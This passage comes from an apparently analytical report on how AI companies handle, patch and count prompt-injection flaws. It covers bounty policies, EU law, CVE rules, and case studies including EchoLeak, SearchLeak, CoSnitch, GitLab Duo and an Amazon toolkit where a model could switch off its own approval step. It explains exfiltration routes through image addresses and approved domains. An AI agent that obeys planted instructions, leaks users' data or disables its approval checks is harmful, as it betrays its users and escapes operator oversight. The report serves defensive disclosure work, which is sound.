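Russell's comparison is limited evidence about where the flaw lies, because Copilot and Claude differ in both model and application. The refusals could have come from Claude's training or from checks around it. HackingPassion adds that on 7 January Microsoft made Claude models available by default in Copilot for most business customers, so someone could have run a better test by trying the same inputs on Claude inside Copilot.

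Russell's comparison answers the claim that nobody can prevent this behaviour, but not Microsoft's point about harm, because a defect that a competitor has avoided may still hurt nobody. Microsoft's point is strong for the system prompt. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, holds that exposing a system prompt is not inherently a vulnerability, but becomes dangerous if the prompt contains secrets or the application relies on it to enforce rules. Running commands in an isolated environment is also harmless if the isolation works. Bypassing the upload filter is harder to dismiss, since Microsoft presumably had a reason to block those files, but Russell would still have had to show what a blocked file could do once it was inside.

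The indirect injection is the most awkward case for Microsoft's criterion. If a stranger's document can make Copilot reveal its instructions to the user, the same route might carry a more harmful request. Microsoft rewards a researcher for finding that request but typically pays nothing for showing that the route exists. This keeps out many reports that wouldn't lead to a fix, but it also means Microsoft may learn about a weakness only after somebody has built a damaging attack on it.

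In January 2026 Microsoft also fixed a Copilot flaw after a report that did meet its criterion. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes the attack, found by the security company Varonis, in which clicking a single link gave an attacker control of the victim's Copilot session and the data it could reach. Russell's reports and this one both involved a model that followed instructions too readily, but only the Varonis report involved a victim.

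### What 264 vendors accept

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have unusually detailed rules. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the wider industry, using 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts. They found that 168 companies had a policy or another way to report a flaw, and the other 96 (36%) had none.

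Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided their policies into 422 passages and coded each by subject, after two of them had independently coded 100 passages and largely agreed. They then sorted all 264 companies by their attitude to AI reports:

| Attitude | Companies | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that encourage AI reports, 29 that list AI flaws among others, 8 that only offer a separate, unpaid channel |
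| Silent | 115 | 66 with their own policies, 49 on bounty platforms whose forms include AI categories |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no reporting channel, 7 that explicitly refuse AI reports |

The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, because nearly all the companies in that group simply provide no way to report anything. Few refuse AI reports outright. A company may also fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor's policy did not mention them, but the company had fixed one that let a prompt injection execute arbitrary code.

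Of the policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 included it and 4 excluded it. For jailbreaks, 3 included them and 8 excluded them. All 17 mentions of unauthorised data access or actions were inclusions. Companies seem to accept AI flaws most readily when the policy describes the harm to security without specifying the method of attack, though the numbers are small. Thacker also classifies his bugs by what the attacker can do.

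Piao and colleagues also counted the companies' reasons for exclusion. In eight cases the company wanted evidence of more impact, in seven it regarded the behaviour as expected, in five it complained that attacks were hard to reproduce, and in four it accepted a low risk. In only two did the company argue that it could not patch the problem. OpenAI, one of these two, used the repair test from the previous section to turn reports away, maintaining that model security issues did not suit a bounty programme because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

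The pattern in rewards is less clear. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less.

The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it predates the newer programmes at Google and OpenAI. It also leaves out most small companies that add a ready-made model to an existing product. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look at such companies suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws. These developers are the most likely to depend on somebody else's model, and a researcher who finds a flaw in their products may have the most trouble finding someone to report it to.

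### Three ways of supplying an agent

Who can fix a flaw depends on who controls the model and who controls the application. The same company may control both, or a developer may rent access to a model that runs on its supplier's computers. A developer can also download an open-weights model, whose trained parameters the maker has released, and run it independently.

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who can change the tools and permissions | Where a report can get lost |
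|---|---|---|---|
| One company makes both | That company | That company | Between its security staff and the people who train its models |
| A developer rents the model | The supplier | The developer | Between the two companies |
| A developer runs open weights | The developer, for its own copy | The developer | With a developer who has no reporting channel, or a maker who cannot update existing copies |

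A company that makes both the model and the application cannot pass the flaw to another company. It can restrict a tool this week and train a more resistant model over the following months. Its employees may still disagree about whose problem it is. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive the traditional reports and data scientists receive the AI ones. If Anthropic's security staff regarded an injection as a model response, for example, they could refer the researcher to the address for model problems, where the staff may not control Claude Code's permissions. OpenAI's practice of moving reports between its programmes reduces this risk, provided that somebody keeps track of them.

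A developer who rents a model can change the prompt, the labels on untrusted text, the tools, the permissions and the approval steps, or switch to another model. The supplier can retrain the model or add filters to its service, but it usually cannot see what a tool call will do in the developer's application. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, reports that Copilot Chat added file names to the user's prompt, so an attacker could write an instruction as a file name. The attack did not work every time in Tenable's tests, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The advisory names GitHub's product as the vulnerable one. That seems right, because the application mixed a stranger's text with the user's, and training a model to respect labels on untrusted text does not help when the developer leaves them off.

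Responsibility is less clear when the developer labels everything correctly and the model still obeys planted text. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of injections that hijack agents, but the agents it names are OpenAI's own, such as ChatGPT Agent. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes an OpenAI model obey planted text much more often, and demonstrates it in Copilot without harming another user. Microsoft can reply that the demonstration had no security impact, or that the flaw is in the model. OpenAI can reply that the researcher hasn't hijacked an OpenAI agent. Either company might still take an interest, but neither clearly promises in its rules to reward the researcher or fix the flaw.

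There may also be a platform between the model and the finished agent, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which lets customers build their own agents. In a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, researchers describe how they built an agent there and got it to leak data without any action by a user. They reported this to Microsoft because it ran the platform. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and responded within two months, apparently with a filter for injected prompts. But the rules for a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty that ran in February and March 2026 excluded vulnerabilities in a "user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". Customers are therefore responsible for giving an agent too many permissions and Microsoft for weaknesses in the platform's defences, though a single attack can easily depend on both.

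A developer who runs an open-weight model can change every part of the system, including the model. Chen and colleagues made Qwen models far more resistant to attack, as did Peng and colleagues, although neither group created the models. A developer with enough skill and computing power could do the same, but most who choose an open model to save money will have neither the staff nor the desire to do so. The original maker can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, so an agent may keep running on an old copy for years. A supplier that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer at once, though some customers will object if their applications then behave differently.

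When no vendor wants a report, a researcher may still be able to sell it to an outside bounty programme. Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' AI products and keeps separate lists for applications and models. For applications such as Cursor, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Atlas browser, it offers $2,500 to $7,500 for unauthorised changes to data and $5,000 to $15,000 for unauthorised execution of commands. For models, it offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past safety training and $100 for extracting a system prompt. But Mozilla can't change another company's model or permissions, so the vendor still has to fix the flaw.

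### What the law requires

Bounty rules are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and hardware, from 11 December 2027, to take care that components from other companies do not compromise the security of their products. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to tell the component's maker and also deal with the problem in its own product. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning.

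The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that susceptibility to injection doesn't count because every model has it. Open weights that a developer ships inside a product are fairly clearly a component of it, but a model reached over the internet is harder to classify. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design, and the Act's introductory text excludes cloud services that other companies developed independently. The Act therefore seems to cover an email program that calls a rented model, but not the model itself. The program's developer would have to manage the risk with permissions, filters or a change of supplier, and could not rely on the Act to make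 the supplier retrain the model. An assistant that exists only as a website may be outside the Act altogether.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which concerns compensation, is broader. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, including software that customers use over the internet. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, so a rented model can qualify. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from the maker of the product or the maker of the component, even if an attacker contributed to the harm.

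A component's maker has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the product that contains the component. In a case about an agent, the model supplier would presumably blame the permissions the developer granted, and the developer would blame the model for following the attacker's instructions. The court would have to decide whether the defect lay in the model or the application, which security researchers have not settled in general. Many victims would have no claim under the directive, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, they could have a claim, but the email assistant's leak of a private summary would not be enough by itself. The victim of the leak would have to rely on data protection law or a contract.

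EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, divides duties by role. Developers must provide security updates where possible, and system operators, the organisations that deploy the system, must pass those updates on to users. Both must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. But the standard uses "developer" for anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so the company that trained the model and the company that built the email assistant are both developers. They would still need a contract to settle which of them must act when a correctly labelled email takes control of the agent.

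## What gets patched

A company that accepts a report about an agent can filter out the attacker's text, retrain the model, remove a permission or an outgoing connection, or fix a mistake in ordinary code. In the cases below, every change whose details have been published was to the application. This is weaker support for calling the flaws application vulnerabilities than it may seem. GitLab, for example, builds its assistant on Anthropic's Claude and can't retrain it, and Microsoft has disclosed very little about what it changed in Copilot.

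### Three attacks on Copilot

In January 2025 the security company Aim found it could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, by sending a user an email. Aim called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the user didn't have to click on anything. Copilot read the email, followed the instructions hidden in it and collected private data from the user's files. The data was then sent out in the address of an image that loaded automatically.

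Microsoft had defences against this kind of attack. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim got past a classifier that looks for injected prompts and a filter that removes links but missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but Aim found a Microsoft Teams address that could carry the data out.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further security problems around the flaw in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft had taken unusually long, partly because it needed time to involve the right teams and explain the attack to them. Microsoft said in a statement it had updated its products and was adding further defences, but it didn't identify the part it had changed.

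Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, which lets business users search their company's emails and files. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot followed the search query in the link as an instruction, searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its reply. By then the browser, which displayed the reply as it arrived, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of approved domains, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address with the stolen data in it.

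In this attack on Copilot, the application presented the attacker's words to the model as the user's own request, so even a model that never obeyed instructions in tool results would have followed them.

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates the patch, which Microsoft again applied on its own servers, to early June 2026. Varonis explains that the attack needed all three faults: the query that acted as an instruction, the late safeguard and the relay through Bing. Repairing any one would have stopped the attack as reported, but Varonis does not say which Microsoft repaired. If Microsoft changed only Bing, an attacker could look for another approved site that fetches addresses on request.

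The attack in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) also began with a link, this time to Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Opening the link immediately ran the attacker's prompt, which made Copilot search the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail, and send the results to the attacker through its tool for fetching web pages. The researchers had learned how to make a prompt run automatically by asking Copilot why it was impossible. Its explanation included an undocumented feature that still worked.

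Varonis also found that a web page could plant an instruction in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instruction stayed active in later conversations until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026. Varonis doesn't describe the patches, but a patch that only blocked new entries would leave any already planted instructions in place.

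### Repeated repairs to GitLab's assistant

In March 2024 a researcher known as joaxcar reported a flaw in Duo Chat, GitLab's assistant for software developers. An attacker could put instructions in a comment on a public issue, a page for discussing a bug or a proposed change. When another user asked Duo about that issue, Duo read a private issue the user could access and offered a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the private text to the attacker. The attack worked about one time in three.

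joaxcar (2024), in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*, separated the report into two problems. Duo treated comments as part of its instructions, which joaxcar thought GitLab would find hard to fix because "this is how LLMs work". Duo also created links to any site, which GitLab could easily prevent by not displaying links, allowing only approved domains or warning users before they left GitLab. These are changes to the application, and would work whatever the comment said.

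GitLab fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-3303, in February 2025. OSV's *CVE-2024-3303* lists 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the fixed versions, but its description doesn't explain what GitLab changed.

The same month, the security company Legit Security reported a similar attack. Hidden text in a public project made Duo copy private source code into the address of an image, which the user's browser then requested. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* does describe the patch, which stopped Duo from displaying images, forms and similar elements that point to sites outside gitlab.com. GitLab told Legit Security that it had also fixed the prompt injection.

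Legit Security published its account on 22 May 2025. Ten days later, rogerace (2025) reported in *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* that hidden comments could still influence another Duo feature, which reviews proposed code changes. When someone with access to a confidential issue asked for a review, Duo included the issue's title in a review it posted on a public page. The attacker only had to read the page, so blocking images from other sites couldn't prevent the leak. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* lists the fixed versions as 18.5.2, 18.4.4 and 18.3.6.

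GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a public list of vulnerabilities, includes another flaw, which GitLab fixed in October 2026. It could let one user insert text into an agent's instructions and make the agent run commands in other users' names. A GitLab employee found the flaw.

### The approval step in Amazon's toolkit

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is an open-source collection of ready-made tools for agents. One tool asks the operator for approval before running Python code. Another lets the model call several tools at once. *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon Web Services, explains that a crafted prompt could make the model use the second tool to turn off the approval step in the first. An attacker could then run any Python code on the agent's machine.

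In version 0.8.5, Amazon changed the tool to read its approval setting from the environment in which the operator starts the agent, so the model can't supply it. The fix therefore works even if the model is completely fooled. AWS advised people who couldn't upgrade yet to remove one of the two tools, and not to give the Python tool to an agent that reads untrusted content.

Amazon had already fixed the same mistake in a neighbouring tool. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), published three weeks earlier, describes a tool for running operating-system commands in which the model could directly switch off the approval step. Two other bulletins from that summer describe related flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) covers a web-request tool that let the model change a network setting even though the operator had restricted where the tool could send a password or key. In AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026),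 the model could control the field that separates different customers' stored memories. In each case, the developers had given the model control over a security setting that was meant to restrict it.

### What each kind of fix can do

Filtering known attack text is usually the quickest fix, because it requires no changes to the model or the rest of the application. A filter stops the reported prompt, and a good one also stops many similar prompts. Attacks that the filter doesn't recognise still get through, as EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier. A company can verify that a filter blocks the original prompt by sending it again, but this is little evidence that it blocks other wordings. A better test is to give new attackers time to adapt to the filter and then measure how often they succeed.

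Retraining can make a model less likely to obey malicious instructions, even in wordings that nobody has reported yet. Some attacks still succeed, and verifying the improvement requires running many attacks on both the old and new models. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of model can matter. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a chatbot for concert tickets with one tool, which fetches any web address. The server had administrative pages that the chatbot could reach but outsiders couldn't. They tried to make seven models misuse the tool, running each attack ten times.

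In the first four columns of the table, the attacker typed requests to the chatbot. In the last column, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and the developer had added stricter rules to the system prompt.

| Model | Detect an internal service | Read user records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
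| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing Llama with Claude Opus 4.6 would have stopped all of these attacks without changing the code. But the administrative pages would still have been open to anyone who found a wording that worked on Claude. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't adapt their attacks to the more resistant models. Ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 26% even if the attempts had been independent, and they weren't, because they took place in one conversation. Testing a single attack can also mislead, since Gemini never helped to detect an internal service but changed data every time.

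The stricter prompt was meant to change the model's behaviour without retraining, by listing the addresses it could fetch and telling it to refuse all others. This blocked every direct attack. When the attack came through the planted review, its success fell from five attempts in ten to none for GPT-oss but rose from six to ten for Llama. The rise doesn't prove that the rules made Llama worse, because the attackers had also changed their text to claim that the list now included the forbidden address. They could try to override the list this way because it existed only as text in the prompt.

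The third kind of fix narrows permissions or outgoing connections. GitLab's restriction on external images is an example, and CaMeL's checks on tool calls are a more thorough version. A restriction stops every attack that needs the blocked action or connection, and the developer can verify it by trying the blocked action directly, without first fooling the model. Attacks can still use whatever the agent is allowed to do. An approved site may pass the data on, as Bing did, or the agent may publish it on a page that the attacker can read, as Duo did. Varonis recommends reviewing lists of approved domains for any site that fetches addresses supplied by users.

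Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking the ticket chatbot's connections to internal addresses unless the application needs them. They also recommend requiring a login on the administrative pages, which had relied on outsiders being unable to reach them. With those changes, the chatbot couldn't expose the pages even if the model followed every instruction in a planted review.

Repairing ordinary code is appropriate when the application handles the model's output unsafely. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that in such cases the model usually gives the attacker a new way to reach an existing vulnerability. They cite a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number without checking whether the order belonged to the person asking, which let a researcher obtain other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The shop could fix this by checking who owns the order, which would also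 protect customers from an attacker who reached the lookup some other way.

Several familiar repairs need to change when a model is involved. Parameterised queries don't prevent SQL injection if the model writes the SQL, because the attacker may influence the query's structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend giving the application a read-only database account where possible, limiting which tables it can read, and rejecting destructive operations. For web pages, they recommend making the model's output safe before displaying it. SearchLeak shows that this has to happen before the browser receives any of the output.

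A code fix can stop the unsafe operation completely, and a developer can verify it with a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. But the fix does not make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, so an attacker may still cause harm through operations that the application performs correctly, such as sending a reply to the wrong person.

### What 116 repaired flaws show

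Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied code repairs more systematically in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches, and found that only 116 of the flaws were related to language models. These make up the LiLCVE dataset.

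In 41 of the 116 vulnerabilities, the attack works only if a model does something, such as writing a query or choosing a tool. Ma and colleagues call these LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. The other 75, which they call LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, are in software built around language models, but an attacker can exploit them without the model doing anything. For example, a program may run malicious code when it loads a model file.

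Of the 41 flaws that need the model, 20 involved a program that executed code or expressions the model had written. Seven involved database queries, and seven involved tools that the model chose or whose arguments it supplied. In the remaining seven, the program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. Developers changed a median of 43 lines to fix these flaws, usually in a single file, compared with 14 lines for the other group. They made all the extra changes where the model's output enters the rest of the program.

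Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI could write the repairs. They combined five repair systems with four models, though two of the systems worked only on Python projects. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every test attack and preserved the program's normal functions. On average, the systems repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need the model and 36.6% of the others. The best combination had a much smaller gap, repairing 22 of the 41 flaws that need the model (54%) and 42 of the 75 others (56%). Newer models would probably do better on both groups.

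Many failed repairs met only one of the two requirements. Depending on the system, 27% to 44% of the failures left some version of the attack working, while 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke a normal function. For example, LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could use a particular command to create files. A repair system blocked queries containing certain words, but this also rejected harmless queries that used a word like "attach". The human developers instead configured the database to block the operation, however the query was worded.

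Another repair system tried to remove dangerous content from a chatbot's messages in one part of the program, but some messages took a different path and escaped the check. The developers' own patch cleaned every message just before it was displayed. In both cases, the better repair was at the point where the harm would occur, so it didn't depend on predicting everything the model might write.

The tests in LiLCVE give a program malicious model output that Ma and colleagues prepared in advance, then check whether the program handles it safely. The tests are repeatable because they never call a live model, and this is the right way to test code that should be safe whatever the model writes. But they don't measure how easily an attacker could get a model to write such output.

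LiLCVE offers only limited evidence about where the flaws lie, because each entry needs a vulnerable version of a program's code and a repaired one. A flaw that a supplier fixed by retraining a model would have no such pair, so it couldn't appear in the dataset. Hosted products with private code, such as Copilot, are also missing. The 41 cases show that developers can repair many flaws by changing the application, but not what share of all flaws they could repair that way.

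### How patches spread

A more resistant model can protect every application that adopts it, including those whose developers have never heard of the attack. But the update may also change other behaviour. OpenAI's training, for example, made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse in conversation. Developers therefore have reason to test an update before adopting it, and some may stay on the old model. There is also no clear test for whether the flaw is gone. Testers can only show that the attacks they tried succeed less often.

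A developer can usually test an application patch before release, but other developers still have to fix the same flaw in their own products. Legit Security found that GitLab Duo displayed parts of a reply before making them safe, and GitLab had patched this by May 2025. A year later, Varonis found the same flaw in Copilot, as part of SearchLeak. When EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, called it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products.

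A repair may not reach other products from the same company. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* reported that Microsoft had fixed Reprompt, an attack that used a link to give Copilot Personal instructions. Varonis expected stronger safeguards in Enterprise Search but found that a similar link worked there too. CoSnitch also used such a link, so Microsoft had to address the same entry point at least three times.

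A shared toolkit can spread a repair more widely. When Amazon repairs Strands, every developer who upgrades gets the repair, though developers with modified copies must add it themselves, as AWS warns. Developers who use another toolkit or write their own tools may repeat the mistake. GCVE lists a similar flaw in MoviePilot, an open-source program whose agent can run commands on the user's computer. Planted text could make the model mark a dangerous command as already confirmed. Gruss suggested to Goldman that the long-term solution could be either models that better distinguish instructions from data or mandatory guardrails in the software developers use to build agents.

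How quickly a patch reaches users also depends on who runs the software. Microsoft could patch Copilot for everyone at once, while organisations that run GitLab on their own computers had to install a new version. Those organisations can at least check which version they have. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* gives the affected version of Copilot as a dash, so customers can't use it to confirm that they have the EchoLeak repair and have to trust Microsoft or try the attack themselves.

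### Whether a blocked prompt is fixed

The security researcher Michael Bargury objects when a company blocks one prompt and calls the prompt injection "fixed". In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, published in April 2025, he argues that another prompt will work, often on the same day. Announcing a fix makes defenders less alert, although the agent can still do for an attacker anything it can do for its user. Bargury thinks vendors have chosen this trade-off between power and risk, and that customers need to see successful attacks to judge whether they accept it.

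He thinks researchers should treat injected prompts like malware. Researchers don't privately report each new malicious program to Microsoft or Apple as an operating system vulnerability. They quickly publish its hash, a short code that identifies the file, so that others can block it, but nobody considers malware fixed because one hash is blocked.

GitLab's experience supports his warning about the word. GitLab said it had remedied the prompt injection in Duo, but soon afterwards rogerace showed that planted text could still control Duo's reviews. The attack used a different feature, so GitLab may have been right about the one Legit Security tested. But a customer who read that GitLab had fixed prompt injection in Duo would have underestimated the remaining risk.

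The comparison with malware is a less convincing argument for publishing prompts. A hash helps defenders recognise a malware file without giving anyone a copy. Hashes would be little use against prompts, because changing one word changes the hash. Publishing the prompt itself would help defenders study the attack, but attackers could also use it immediately or adapt it to another product.

Private reporting is most useful when the company can repair part of the attack. Bargury accepts this, and wants such reports to address the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. Aim, for example, waited to publish EchoLeak until Microsoft had completed its repair. If Aim had published after Microsoft's first attempt in April, attackers could have used the remaining problems before Microsoft found them in May. When Aim did publish, it did so in the hope that other vendors would check their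 own products.

But waiting can also put users at risk. Microsoft took about eight months to patch CoSnitch, and during that time Copilot's users had no public warning about the links or the planted memories. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack. A deadline for publication would limit such delays, and the vendor could make its announcement more useful by saying which part it had changed. GitLab's customers can look for other ways Duo might leak data because they know it no longer displays images from outside sites, while Copilot's customers know only that Microsoft has stopped the attacks that researchers reported.

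## How vulnerabilities and incidents are counted

EchoLeak and SearchLeak each have a CVE ID, so each adds one to the public count of vulnerabilities in Copilot and nothing to the count for any model. Such counts are weak evidence of where the flaws lie because they depend heavily on the rules for assigning IDs. Under those rules, one injection technique can count as six vulnerabilities, one or none.

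### What earns an ID

CVE IDs come from numbering authorities, which are often the makers of the affected products. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for these authorities took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules distinguish between what an authority must, should and may do. Most of the guidance on whether a vulnerability exists uses "should", which leaves a lot to the authority's judgement.

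An authority should not count behaviour that has no security impact. If planted text only makes an assistant write its summary in rhyme, that behaviour does not get an ID. The attack on the email assistant has a security impact because a stranger gets the user's mail.

Rule 4.1.6 is harder to apply. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or mitigation should not count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Antivirus software is one example, because it will always miss some malware. A classifier that looks for injected prompts is similarly imperfect, so a new wording that gets past it shouldn't get an ID. Someone could extend the argument to the model's training, which makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions but doesn't prevent it. A planted instruction that works would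 then not count as a vulnerability either.

That extension goes too far when the attack does damage. Malware that evades antivirus software may exploit a hole in the operating system, and that hole can still have its own ID. Similarly, rule 4.1.6 may exempt the failure to recognise an injected email, but not the application's failure to stop private mail from then being sent to a stranger. The exception for ineffective methods is also open to argument, because the rules set no threshold between a fundamentally ineffective method and an imperfect one. The Meta-SecAlign training, which adaptive attackers nearly always beat, looks fundamentally ineffective, whereas SecPO's occasional failures look more like ordinary imperfection.

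Under Rule 4.1.3, an authority should count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or makes the product behave in ways that would surprise users. An assistant that comes with sending on and approval off seems to qualify, as does a chat window that loads images from any site. The authority should not count the setting if the user turned approval off and the documentation made the risk clear. It may also leave out a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. A developer can therefore reduce the count by writing better warnings, even if the product is no safer.

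### Six applications and one model

After deciding that something is a vulnerability, an authority has to decide how many there are. Under rule 4.2.11, flaws that a developer can fix independently should get separate IDs, but rule 4.1.10 merges conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination. In the email assistant, two such conditions seem to be that the model follows the attacker's instructions and that the assistant has permission to send mail. The attack would therefore normally get one ID, not separate IDs for the model and the application. The record has to name at least one affected product and could name both.

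When the same flaw affects several products, rule 4.2.13 requires a single ID if they share the vulnerable code and recommends separate IDs if they don't. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or follow its specification. Each known vulnerable implementation must get its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and one ID must cover them all if there isn't. For example, if a network protocol can be implemented safely, each unsafe implementation gets its own ID, but if following the protocol always makes an implementation unsafe, a single ID covers them all.

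This resembles the disagreement about agents. Suppose six companies use the same model to build six applications that share no code: an email assistant, a calendar assistant, a coding agent, a shopping assistant, a support chatbot and a log reviewer. A researcher finds one way of wording planted text that causes harm in all six.

| How the authority sees the case | Rule | IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Each application has a flaw that its developer can fix separately | 4.2.11 | 6 |
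| Developers can use the model securely, and these six did not | 4.2.14 | 6 |
| Nobody can use the model securely | 4.2.14 | 1 |
| The model itself counts as vulnerable code that all six share | 4.2.13 | 1 |
| The wording only gets past an imperfect defence | 4.1.6 | 0 |
| Unsure whether secure use is possible, or whether the products share vulnerable code | 4.2.14, 4.2.13 | 6 |
| Unsure whether the issues can be fixed separately | 4.2.12 | 1 |

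The last two rows conflict because the rules resolve different doubts in different ways. Rule 4.2.12 is better suited to two issues in one product, such as two leaks in the email assistant. The other two rules are written for several products, so an authority that couldn't decide where this flaw lay would probably issue six IDs, which would be counted as six application vulnerabilities. If it couldn't decide whether there was a vulnerability, it should still assign an ID under rule 4.4.3 so that people could discuss the issue.

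Whether a secure use exists may depend on which of the six applications is considered. A developer can make an assistant that only summarises mail much safer by removing its permission to send, but the log reviewer has no such permission to remove. Under a literal reading of rule 4.2.14, it matters only whether some secure way of using the functionality exists, and the summarising assistant suggests that one does. The log reviewer's developer would then get an ID for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix completely. An authority could instead treat the model's judgement of logs as separate functionality with no secure use. The total would still be six, but one of the IDs would cover every log reviewer built on that model.

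The count could also be higher than six. If each of the six applications leaked data through images, outgoing mail and web requests, and the developers had to fix each leak separately, there would be 18 IDs. If the researcher had time to test only two applications, there would be two IDs, one for each, because the rule covers only known vulnerable implementations.

### Who makes the decision

The numbering authority whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an ID. For a flaw in the email assistant, that is usually the assistant's developer, if the developer is an authority. But if the developer decides that the flaw is in another company's component, it must notify that company and, if that company is also an authority, let it decide first whether to assign an ID.

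OpenAI is one of the authorities that assign IDs, and its policy makes an ID for a hosted model unlikely. It generally assigns IDs for flaws in software it distributes, but not for problems on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also excludes model safety problems, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses". It doesn't specify whether following a planted instruction counts as a model safety problem. The one ID that rule 4.2.14 requires when a model can't be used securely could therefore be hard to obtain.

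The Program can override an authority's refusal to assign an ID. If the flaw is already public and the authority refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, the organisation that supervises the authority must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another authority assign the ID. If the flaw isn't public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher must use a dispute procedure. A developer with authority status can assign an ID to a flaw it acknowledges in its own application without any of these steps.

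### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for running AI models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models should hardly ever get CVE IDs. It describes a model as a mathematical system stored in a file that other software loads, and says vulnerabilities are in the surrounding code, such as the parts that manage sessions or unpack files. It says the other problems people propose as model CVEs are either tampering with the supply of models and data, which it would track by other means, or statistical behaviour that all such models share.

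NVIDIA suggests asking two questions before assigning an ID to a model. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violated a security property? Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. It compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through an application's queries. The database works as designed, so the vulnerability is in the application.

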